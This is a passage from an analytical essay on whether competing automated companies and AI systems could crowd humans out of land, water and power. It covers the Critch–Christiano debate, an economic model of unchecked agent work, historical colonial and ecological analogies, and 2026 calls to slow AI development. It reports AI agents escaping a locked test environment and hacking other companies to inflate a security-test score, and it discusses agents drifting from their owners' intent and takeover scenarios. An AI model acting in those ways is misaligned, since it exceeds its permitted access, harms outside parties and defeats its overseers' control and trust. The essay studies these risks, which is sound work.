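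That limit also disappears in orbit. Panels in the right orbit get sunlight almost all the time, and the machines can radiate their heat into space. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of panels, over a thousand times the area of the International Space Station's, and more than 1 square kilometre of radiators. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Its researchers estimated that orbital data centres could compete on cost with those on Earth if launch prices fell below about 200 dollars a kilogram. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres.

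Technology can therefore separate machines from the resources that people need, but competing companies may not use it. A company that pays extra to build in orbit is at a disadvantage to one that builds over a nearby valley, unless the valley is protected or orbit becomes cheaper. The planet's capacity to shed heat is an open-access commons, like Hardin's pasture. Computers can tolerate a hotter climate than crops can. If the computers' owners did not need the crops, they would lose little from the warming and have little reason to agree on a limit.

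### A model of agents as rival consumers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the resources that AI agents use as subtracted directly from what people can have. It starts from the cost of checking AI work. Companies use an agent for a task when it is cheaper than a person, and people check the result only if checking costs less than some budget. Computing power keeps making agents cheaper, but human time and experience limit checking, so the unchecked share of the work tends to grow.

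Some of that unchecked work fails to do what people wanted, even though it passes automated tests and meets its targets. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality and measure it as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work the agents do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ is alignment, the degree to which the agents do what people intend, from 0 to 1. The stock of machines, buildings and other capital then grows each year by what the economy produces, less human consumption, less wear, and less X. The more X takes, the less is left for people to consume or invest.

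The following invented figures, with wear at a tenth of output, show how this can produce either a large gain or a loss.

| | Early stage | Later, well checked | Later, poorly checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Work by agents (L) | 100 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share verified (s) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alignment (τ) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Leak (X) | 4 | 70 | 1,470 |
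| Wear | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Left for consumption and investment | 896 | 2,180 | 780 |

Output grows by the same amount in both later cases. People end up with more than twice as much as before if they check the work well, but with less than they started with if they check it poorly, even though official statistics show a boom.

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking tends to get worse unless somebody pays to prevent it. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which agents take over first. Experts who correct an agent also produce the data that trains its successor to work without them. Using one AI system to check another looks cheap, but the two may share blind spots.

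Alignment also depends on continued oversight. In the simplest version of the model, it settles at T/(T + ηg), where T is the effort people put into oversight, g is the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, and η is how quickly agents drift when nobody corrects them. If g is 0.4 and η is 1, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 increases alignment from 0.2 to about 0.56. Because g grows with computing power, a fixed amount of oversight maintains less alignment each year.

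The model predicts a gain when investment in training, monitoring and safety research keeps the leak small, and a loss when the leak grows faster than productivity. Catalini and colleagues propose capping agent work so that X stays within a fixed budget. With a budget of 70, the well-checked economy could use all 7,000 units of agent work, but the poorly checked one only about 333. A company has little reason to accept such a cap on its own, because it keeps the savings from unchecked work while others bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies pay for the harm.

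Whether the leak counts as a loss also depends on a value judgement that the economics does not settle. Catalini and colleagues represent it with a parameter, λ, for how much the agents' own consumption matters. If λ is 0, the agents are tools and the leak is pure waste. If λ is 1, they are humanity's successors, and a world in which human consumption falls to nothing could still count as a success if the agents' lives were good enough.

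The predictions depend on equations that Catalini and colleagues have not fitted to data. The model measures X, the leak, as an amount of agent work and then subtracts it one for one from output, without any estimate of how much a unit of bad work uses up. They call the leak a predator on the economy, but X does not shrink when output does, whereas a real predator starves when its prey runs out. The model also does not represent land, water and energy separately, so it cannot distinguish a shortage that new factories would end from one that nothing would end.

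In the model, the leak is zero whenever alignment is perfect, however much the agents consume. But people could still lose out, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. A data centre that runs exactly as its owner wishes can outbid a town for water.

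## Would human owners and the low cost of keeping people alive be protection enough?

A data centre that outbids a town for water has human owners, who need food, water and air like everyone else. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users want, based an objection on this when he and Critch debated the production web in 2021. He argued that if a company's AI serves its shareholders, it will not ruin what they need to live. He added that looking after people costs so little that a company would gain almost nothing by refusing.

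### Would an aligned company let its shareholders starve?

In Critch's story, automated companies come to pursue production for its own sake. Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce a great deal and reinvest the proceeds, but saw no reason the proceeds should never reach the shareholders. He argued that an aligned company could use the same robots as its rivals and trade with the same suppliers. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as other companies worked to secure electricity, and it would warn its board long before then. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the software in the story was simply failing its own users, which can happen without competition.

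Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that owners might knowingly give some of it up. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them. The software may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board accepts this because its competitors have done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop first without falling behind. Even tiny shortfalls in alignment matter if enough of them compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

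Christiano called such a system plainly misaligned. If software keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants, its makers have failed at what alignment research is meant to achieve. The dispute is partly over the word "misaligned", but the two also differ on what to do. Christiano would fix the software, while Critch also wants to ease the competition that makes boards accept poor software.

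Another participant gave an example in which competition causes nearly all the harm. Two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human welfare and 0.1 to the resources they control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either can seize 12 units of resources from the other, but doing so lowers human welfare by 1 unit. Seizing them is worth 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 to the system that seizes them, whatever the other does. If both do it, the resources cancel out, human welfare falls by 2, and each system ends up 1.8 worse off, like Hardin's herdsmen. The participant also gave two reasons to doubt the example. A system that did only what it expected its owners to approve would not start the contest. And a system too bad at bargaining to end it would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

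### How much does it cost to look after people?

Christiano's second argument is that a family can save less than other owners and still become immensely rich and keep much of its influence. Suppose most owners save and reinvest 99 percent of their income, one family saves 95 percent, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share saved. When everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the family's has grown by 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900-fold. The family then holds about 69 percent of its former share of the world's wealth. Christiano put the figure at about half, but his point still holds.

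| Share of income saved | Growth in wealth while others grow 10,000-fold | Share of the world's wealth, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Families that spend half their income lose nearly all their influence, so the argument depends on spending being a small part of income. It could be in a very large economy. If output were 10,000 times what it is now, people could consume as much as the world produces today and use only 0.01 percent of the total.

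Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but he saw the danger in the early years. When the economy is only twice its present size, the same consumption takes half of output, although bare survival would take far less. Supervision can also slow a company's growth, which the savings example leaves out. Suppose a company whose board checks its decisions grows by 20 percent a year and one that runs unchecked grows by 30 percent. After twenty years, the supervised company's size relative to its rival is a fifth of what it was. Feeding people takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows, but having people check decisions may hold companies back more as machines speed up. Christiano's arithmetic covers the cost of feeding people, and Critch's story about boards covers the effect of supervision.

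Food may also still need a lot of land even when it is cheap. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land, so a solar-powered machine economy that left it alone would give up about a tenth of its possible sites. That is more than 0.01 percent, but a rival that took the land would gain the advantage only once, while a faster growth rate compounds every year.

Christiano thought other forces would outweigh differences in saving. Taxes already move far more wealth from heavy savers to light ones, and armies at war seize even more. He therefore thought competition was more likely to harm people through war and insecure property.

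### Would the ruthless win?

Critch's fullest account of how small advantages add up involves two societies that both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a group comes to put efficiency above everything else. Its companies grow faster than the rest, but by too little to alarm anyone, until the group dominates its society. The other society feels threatened and lets a similar group expand. The two groups want the same simple thing, so they cooperate more easily than the two societies can, and together they displace both societies.

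Christiano asked why the ruthless group should grow faster. People who care about human happiness can also invest to have influence later, and he calculated that they lose little by caring. He also doubted that ruthless companies would help one another. If American widget makers gave their best methods to Chinese ones, they would lose ground to American firms that charged for theirs. Competition thus rewards companies for guarding their knowledge, which also serves their own country.

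Critch answered that automated companies negotiate faster, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain. That is ordinary trade, and it doesn't explain why such deals should cut out the owners. Christiano repeatedly asked for a concrete case and did not get one. His argument was stronger on this point, though the boards that give up their meetings are at least the beginning of a mechanism for cutting owners out.

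Carl Shulman, another participant, expected governments to step in. A few powers produce most of the world's output. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that an unregulated race would kill them too. The powers could accept slower growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman conceded that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

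Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race one another into extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance that a single AI system would take over the world at no more than about 3 percent. By 2024 he had become far more pessimistic.

### What protects an owner who does no work?

Even if Christiano is right, shareholding protects only people who own shares. The richest tenth of American households hold more than four-fifths of the shares that households own, according to the Federal Reserve, and much of the world's population owns none.

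Tom Davidson applies a similar objection to the slower loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that when people can no longer earn wages, the income from companies and land still goes to their human owners. AI systems might earn wages, but because computers are easy to multiply, competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely rich and powerful, while most others lose out. He guesses that a world in which engineers solve alignment but everyone still loses control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

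His critics, some of whom had co-written the original paper, doubted that people could keep up as investors. One noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. That may be changing. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, although by then the company was already very valuable.

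Kulveit's main reply was that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now. Another critic answered that a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Once nobody can earn a wage, anyone who loses their savings may starve too.

Davidson suggested that the state could make people less reliant on yearly benefits by taxing AI once to give everyone a sum of money, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. An endowment of 500,000 dollars that earned 4 percent above inflation would pay 20,000 a year. People would no longer need parliament to vote them an income, but they would still need courts to uphold their ownership and a government that did not confiscate the money.

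Taxing automated companies could also be difficult, because what machines consume can look like investment. A company that takes in 100 million dollars and spends 90 million on more computers reports a profit of 10 million. A 50 percent tax on that profit raises 5 million, while the same rate on all its income would raise 50 million. Davidson accepted that AI systems could escape tax by blurring the line between consumption and investment.

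Kulveit compared future owners to British kings. Customs officers still collect money in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer has any real say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. If the comparison holds, human owners would notice that they were losing control, and some would fight. The royal family also kept its palaces, which suggests that a title can still provide an income after it stops conferring power. Kulveit and colleagues would call that relative disempowerment.

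Courts may still enforce the claims of people who contribute nothing to production, either because those who control the courts need the same rules for their own property or because voters can replace them. Retired people keep their pensions today largely for these reasons. Both could weaken, since a government might protect large holdings and cancel small ones, and one that no longer needed its citizens would have less to fear from ignoring an election. The low cost of keeping people alive helps, because paying them an income may cost a government less than fighting them.

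Owners might also stop wanting to protect themselves. Davidson expects people with money to pay for films, news and ideas that do them good. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want. As an example, he said that even Elon Musk is influenced by anonymous social media accounts, some of them run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money. Davidson answered that people usually lose influence when they hold ideas that harm them, so others are less likely to copy those ideas.

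### Would people resist?

Davidson thinks people could use AI to help them deal with a gradual loss of influence as it happened. Jedlička expects a more turbulent response. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide society into a bloc that lives off the industry and another that has lost work and independence to it. He also expects countries to diverge. European labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each slow or redirect AI in ways that American institutions would not, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

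Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. Such an upheaval could prevent what people feared. Kulveit and colleagues assume instead that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. Jedlička concedes that a government can strengthen the existing order by suppressing unrest, and that people could lose influence for a long time before any revolt. His own examples are not encouraging, because the machine-breaking he cites had mostly short-lived effects.

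### Can the rivals agree to slow down?

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,324 signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet call for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, they warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Critch's boards are also under pressure not to slow down alone.

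A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to raise their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training. Anthropic later took similar steps over incidents of its own, but both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies, which Berkowitz (2026) says rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

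Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and wants the government to be able to block training or release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

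Invented numbers make the gap between 14 days and 90 easier to understand. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build. In two years, a company that never waits builds six generations, one that waits 14 days each time builds five, and one that waits 75 days each time builds three. If all of them wait 75 days, they stay in the same order. A company can wait briefly on its own without falling far behind, but a long wait probably needs a law or an agreement that binds its rivals.

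On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, a view closer to Critch's than to Christiano's.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, leads the opposition. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a leading company uses the rules to hold back competitors. When a bill he attributed to Anthropic circulated in October, he objected that its threshold, based on the computing used in training, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay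 for the harm they cause, and thinks the companies can slow down without a new law (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that he also told reporters the fears were becoming "a panic".

Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on everyone's speed helps whoever is ahead, and the whaling companies of 1932 also had commercial reasons to agree on quotas. But a company can want an advantage and still be right about the danger. His advice to slow down voluntarily does not address the signatories' claim that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Liability would help with damage that a court can trace and a company can pay for, but not with the worst outcomes.

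Karpf criticises Amodei from the other side. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting AI companies police themselves, especially one that is winning the race. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may change the prospects for a law.

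In the model fishery, an agreement was easier to reach with fewer parties, and only a few companies lead in AI. An agreement among them would also help outsiders by giving everyone time to prepare. However, the five elements of Amodei's plan concern how companies build and test models. They might delay a production web, but they would not determine who owns the automated companies or whether governments can tax them.

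### What would change their minds?

Christiano and Davidson both asked for a detailed mechanism. Christiano asked how companies devoted only to output would outcompete companies whose owners want more than output. Davidson asked for specific activities that harm people, such as ending food production, and an estimate of how strongly competition would reward them. One such incentive is that solar developers can outbid wheat farmers for land, though this does not threaten the food supply at today's demand for electricity.

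Critch expects big technology companies to work hard on making their systems obey them, so he urges researchers new to the field to study cooperation between companies and countries. If the companies stopped trying, he would urge those researchers to work on alignment instead.

Both sides could measure how much work supervision takes and how much it slows a company down. If a small team can check an automated company in a couple of days without slowing it much, the boards Critch describes have little reason to stop checking. If companies that drop the checks clearly outgrow those that keep them, Christiano should be less confident in human owners. The same applies to safety in general. One critic of Davidson expects safe AI systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, which would push companies towards the unsafe kind even if engineers knew how to build both.

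They also disagree about whether the powerful can make a deal. Davidson thinks a few dozen leaders who meet repeatedly and have honest AI advisers could stop a race that would ruin them all. His critics reply that the leaders would have no obviously fair way to divide the gains. Some leaders might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power, knowing that their AI would do as it pleased afterwards. A deal between the United States and China would be the hardest to reach. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it would not limit what either government builds.

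## How far does the environmental record tell us what would happen to humans?

In the debate over the production web, Carl Shulman expected governments to stop an AI race that would kill their own leaders. He compared the danger to nuclear weapons, which could also kill the leaders, rather than to climate change, where most of the harm falls on foreigners and later generations. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and never fired one at each other. Delegates to the whaling commission had no such personal stake in saving the blue whale, because they did not expect its extinction to kill them.

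But a nuclear attack is sudden, and a leader considering one knows that retaliation could arrive within the hour. In Critch's story the danger builds up over years, each step benefits whoever takes it, and nobody can say which step is the last safe one. This pattern is closer to climate change, even though the leaders in the story are among the victims. Another participant in the debate placed the two cases at opposite ends of a range, with the avoidance of nuclear war as the hopeful comparison and climate policy as the gloomy one.

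| | Environmental record | People in Critch's scenario | Effect on people's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | States, fleets and companies run by people | Companies run largely by AI systems | Depends on whose wishes the systems follow |
| What runs short | Whales, fish, clean water, clean air | Farmland, fresh water, energy | Much the same |
| Who speaks for it | Scientists and campaigners, often late | People themselves | Better |
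| Do the competitors need it? | Whalers needed whales, and polluters needed air | Human owners need food and water, but machines may not | Worse |
| Can the damage be undone? | Often, if some survive and the taking stops | Only if people keep enough power to stop it | Worse |

Whether rivals protect a commons probably depends most on whether they need it themselves. In December 1952 smog killed at least 4,000 people in London, where Parliament sits, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act less than four years later. By contrast, nobody in Moscow breathed the dust from the Aral Sea. Machines would not need air. Microsoft filled an undersea container of servers with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than ordinary air, and thought this might be one reason the servers lasted so well. The machines' human owners would still need air, which was the basis of Christiano's objection to the story.

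### What people can do that whales could not

People can vote, sue, strike, buy shares and fight, and they are present when governments write the rules. They also build the AI systems, and engineers choose, imperfectly, what to train them to do, whereas whales had no influence over what whaling companies wanted. If the engineers succeed, many of the machines in an automated economy will be working to keep people alive, an advantage no earlier commons had.

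Some of these powers work only while somebody needs the people who use them. A strike, for example, works because it stops production. In the interview Wiblin published, Duvenaud argues that governments can tolerate road blockades and civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and little time for them. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks, a state that allowed protest under today's rules would collapse, so any party in power would restrict it. He also expects people who live on public payments to turn on one another, since a larger share for one group may leave less for the rest.

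In 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and unemployment was similar in Germany, but only the United States remained a democracy. Mass unemployment therefore does not by itself determine what a government will do. The 1930s are only a partial test, though, because people in both countries generally expected the jobs to come back.

Votes and lawsuits should remain effective longer than strikes, because they require only that officials count the ballots and obey the judges. They are also strongest now, while officials, judges and soldiers are still human and could refuse an order to ignore a vote or a ruling.

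### Peoples between rival empires

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live among far more capable machines much as pensioners live in a foreign country. Pensioners need laws that protect their property, and the machines would want such laws anyway to keep the peace with one another. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an online essay, quotes him and argues that AI systems may cooperate much more easily than people do. One reader replied that European states fought one another constantly, yet divided up other continents among themselves more or less peacefully. The reader thought that a Native American who advised his people to sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power would have been disastrously wrong.

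The partition of Africa fits this well. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and invited no African ruler. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

Historians of North America describe a less one-sided relationship. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) covers the country around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815, where for decades neither the French nor the Algonquian-speaking peoples could force the other to do anything. The French wanted furs and, above all, allies against the British, so their officials gave presents, settled quarrels and compromised over matters such as how to respond to a killing. Farther east, the Iroquois made peace with both the French and the British in 1701 and stayed largely neutral between them for half a century.

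The arrangement broke down when one of the rivals left. After Britain defeated France in Canada, General Jeffery Amherst cut back the presents and the supply of gunpowder. Native nations rose in 1763 and captured eight British forts. Britain resumed the presents and forbade settlers to cross the Appalachians. Twenty years later it ceded the region to the United States in a peace treaty that did not mention its Native allies. Those allies had British support again in the War of 1812, but after 1815 no other empire competed with the Americans there, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act.

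A country can also survive between rivals because each would rather leave it alone than let the other have it. Britain and France both preferred a buffer between Burma and Indochina, which helped Siam, now Thailand, stay independent, though it had to give up Laos and other territory. The same kind of preference did much to bring about the Antarctic Treaty.

Some peoples did well by joining the stronger side. The Tlaxcalans helped Hernán Cortés conquer the Aztecs, their old enemies. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, they won exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and keep their own names, and somewhat better jobs. The essay leaves open whether every people could have gained from such a bargain or the Tlaxcalans gained at the others' expense.

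The conquerors did not have to be united, either. Kokotajlo (2020), who studied the conquistadors as a precedent for AI, stresses that they had only a small share of the world's resources and a modest technical lead. In 1520 Cortés had to fight a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He won, recruited most of its men and went on to take the Aztec capital.

The European conquests in the Americas are hard to use as evidence because disease aided the conquerors. By some estimates, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years, and no machine would have that accidental advantage. Europeans conquered most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, only in the late nineteenth century.

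The historian Patrick Wolfe drew a distinction that carries over better. He argued that colonists who wanted people's labour exploited them, while colonists who wanted land for their own settlers drove people off it or killed them. Critch's scenario resembles the second case, because the automated companies have no use for people's labour but can use the land people live on.

### Horses, farm animals and landlords

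American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. Tractors replaced them. By 1960 about 3 million were left, and most of the land had gone over to food and to feed for other animals. The number fell by a little over 5 percent a year, slowly enough that much of the decline could come from owners not breeding replacements, though they also sent many horses to slaughter. Numbers have since recovered to several million because people keep horses for riding. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses.

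Horses are a good guide to what happens to demand for workers once a machine does their job more cheaply, but a poor guide to what the workers do next. Horses could not own shares in the tractor company or vote to tax it, and their owners decided whether they would have foals.

Farm animals have the opposite problem, since people need them and still treat most of them badly. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens that have lived about six weeks. Being useful keeps the animals' numbers up but does almost nothing for their welfare, which counts against Duvenaud's claim in the interview that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy they can no longer follow to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

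Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers too, and used violence to make them work. Dependence seems to protect those who can withhold what the powerful need. A free worker can leave and a conscript army can mutiny, but a hen can do neither. Hens rely on people to speak for them, and those people have won them a little protection. The European Union banned bare battery cages in 2012 but still allows larger cages.

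For people who own property, the English landed aristocracy is a closer match. Duvenaud points out that landowners had estates and political connections and saw industry growing around them, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. In 1846 a Parliament still full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of grain high. Competition from American wheat lowered their rents from the 1870s, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. The decline took most of a century, and most of these families stayed comfortable throughout. Owners of an automated economy might lack one advantage the aristocracy had, which was being displaced by other humans who lived under the same laws and often married into their families.

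### Does competition between states help the people inside them?

Rivalry could also harm people through their own governments. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), MacInnes and co-authors argue that states must adopt whatever makes them strong or lose ground to states that do. Kulveit and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". On this view, an invention that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones.

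Early farming may be an example. Skeletons from many regions suggest that the first farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farmland feeds more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so farmers could raise larger forces and take the foragers' land.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that although technology only opens a door, as the old saying goes, military and economic competition "forces us through". *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two hundred years, supports part of this. It finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among many states than when a few dominate, because leaders fear attack or coercion by rivals that modernise first. Faster adoption is not always bad for people, since railways and telephones spread this way too. But the finding suggests that a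 world of many rivals would automate sooner, whatever its citizens preferred.

Competition can also improve how governments treat people, as it seems to have done when states extended schooling and political rights to get skilled workers and willing armies. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* describes another route. If workers and money can cross borders, a ruler has to provide decent public services to keep them, even without elections. In the study's model, competition between states takes the place of democracy. Citizens have less reason to fight for the vote and rulers have less reason to refuse it, so countries should become more or less democratic less often. Since the Second World War, countries' levels of democracy have changed less where their neighbours were financially open, which fits this prediction. The test is indirect, because financial openness measures how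 easily money can leave more than how easily workers can.

Providing for people becomes a net cost to a ruler if they stop being useful. Suppose a worker pays 100 a year in tax and will emigrate unless the state spends 30 on schools and clinics for the family. Providing them leaves the ruler 70 better off. If machines take over the work and the family pays no tax, the same services cost the ruler 30 and bring in nothing, and a neighbouring ruler has no reason to attract the family either. The hopeful account of competition and the gloomy one from MacInnes and co-authors therefore describe the same mechanism. They differ because the hopeful one describes a period in which strong states needed healthy, educated people.

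### Are several rival AIs safer than one?

If AI systems end up with most of the power, people might still benefit from having several of them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if a large number coexist, about a tenth of them will side with people. People might also tip the balance between coalitions of machines, as small states sometimes do between large ones.

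With twenty systems whose values are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 88 percent. The chance that seven or more are friendly, just over a third, is about 0.2 percent. People would probably have an ally but almost never a majority, so the argument depends on what a small minority can do. In a peaceful world, a small minority could do a great deal, because feeding everybody would take only a small part of a large economy. It might do very little in a war, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting between machines. Their preference for several systems over one depends on the assumption that such wars would be rare.

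The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because companies train their systems by similar methods on much the same data. If all twenty shared one flaw, the chance of having an ally would fall back to 10 percent.

The rivalry would also have to last for humans to keep benefiting from it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading system that attacks as soon as it can and a follower that defends itself as soon as it can. The leader ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to build a defence. If an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three, a follower two months behind is safe after five months and both systems survive, but a follower four months behind is a month too late. Human allies would then have nobody left to play off against the winner, like the Great Lakes peoples after 1815.

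*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other dangers of a single winner, which might permanently impose its values on everyone, attract ruthless people who want to control it, or frighten a nuclear power into striking before it was complete. A world of many systems has its own dangers, including wider access to biological and cyber weapons and races that nobody can stop. One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative that negotiates for them at machine speed. That would help members who cannot follow what the others are doing, but the representatives would need enough resources of their own to give the others a reason to bargain with them.

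### What the record changes in a forecast

A forecast for humans depends heavily on which cases the forecaster counts. Historians have studied whales and poisoned rivers because something went badly wrong. Some writers on AI start instead from all the species that people live alongside. People avoid jellyfish, protect bees because they need them and ignore most plankton. These cases suggest less harm, as do the extinction figures. Between 1 and 2 percent of mammal species have died out since 1500, although about a quarter are now at risk.

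Survival is a low standard, however. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million for people and 630 million for their livestock. Most wild land mammal species have survived, but they make up only about 2 percent of the combined weight, even though few of the people who took their habitat meant to harm them.

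Kulveit and colleagues see a similar split in the Indigenous cultures of North America. These are in some ways livelier than ever, with new art, wider sharing of knowledge and closer ties between tribes, but they have little influence in the states that surround them. Human culture could likewise flourish in an economy that people no longer direct.

A forecast like Critch's multiplies three chances: that automated producers stop needing people, that people lose the power to protect themselves, and that the producers take what people live on. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 92 percent, given the ones before it, to reach the 77 percent that Critch's estimates imply for extinction by this route. Invented chances of 50, 80 and 25 percent would give 10 percent.

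History offers little evidence about how likely producers are to stop needing people, since no technology has yet replaced all human work. It does support a high estimate of the chance that people would lose power if that happened. The Great Lakes peoples lost most of their power once no empire needed them as allies, and the English landowners lost much of theirs despite having votes, money and plenty of warning.

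The precedents suggest a lower figure for the last step, because in most of them a remnant survived, though often after terrible losses and on much less land. But the precedents are least reliable here, because the winners were always people, who needed the same air and food as the losers, and some of whom took the losers' side. Whales, for example, gained votes in the whaling commission because some people cared about them. The survivors give some reason for hope if automated companies have owners or software that care about people in the same way. But none of these cases involves winners that are indifferent to people and need nothing that people need.
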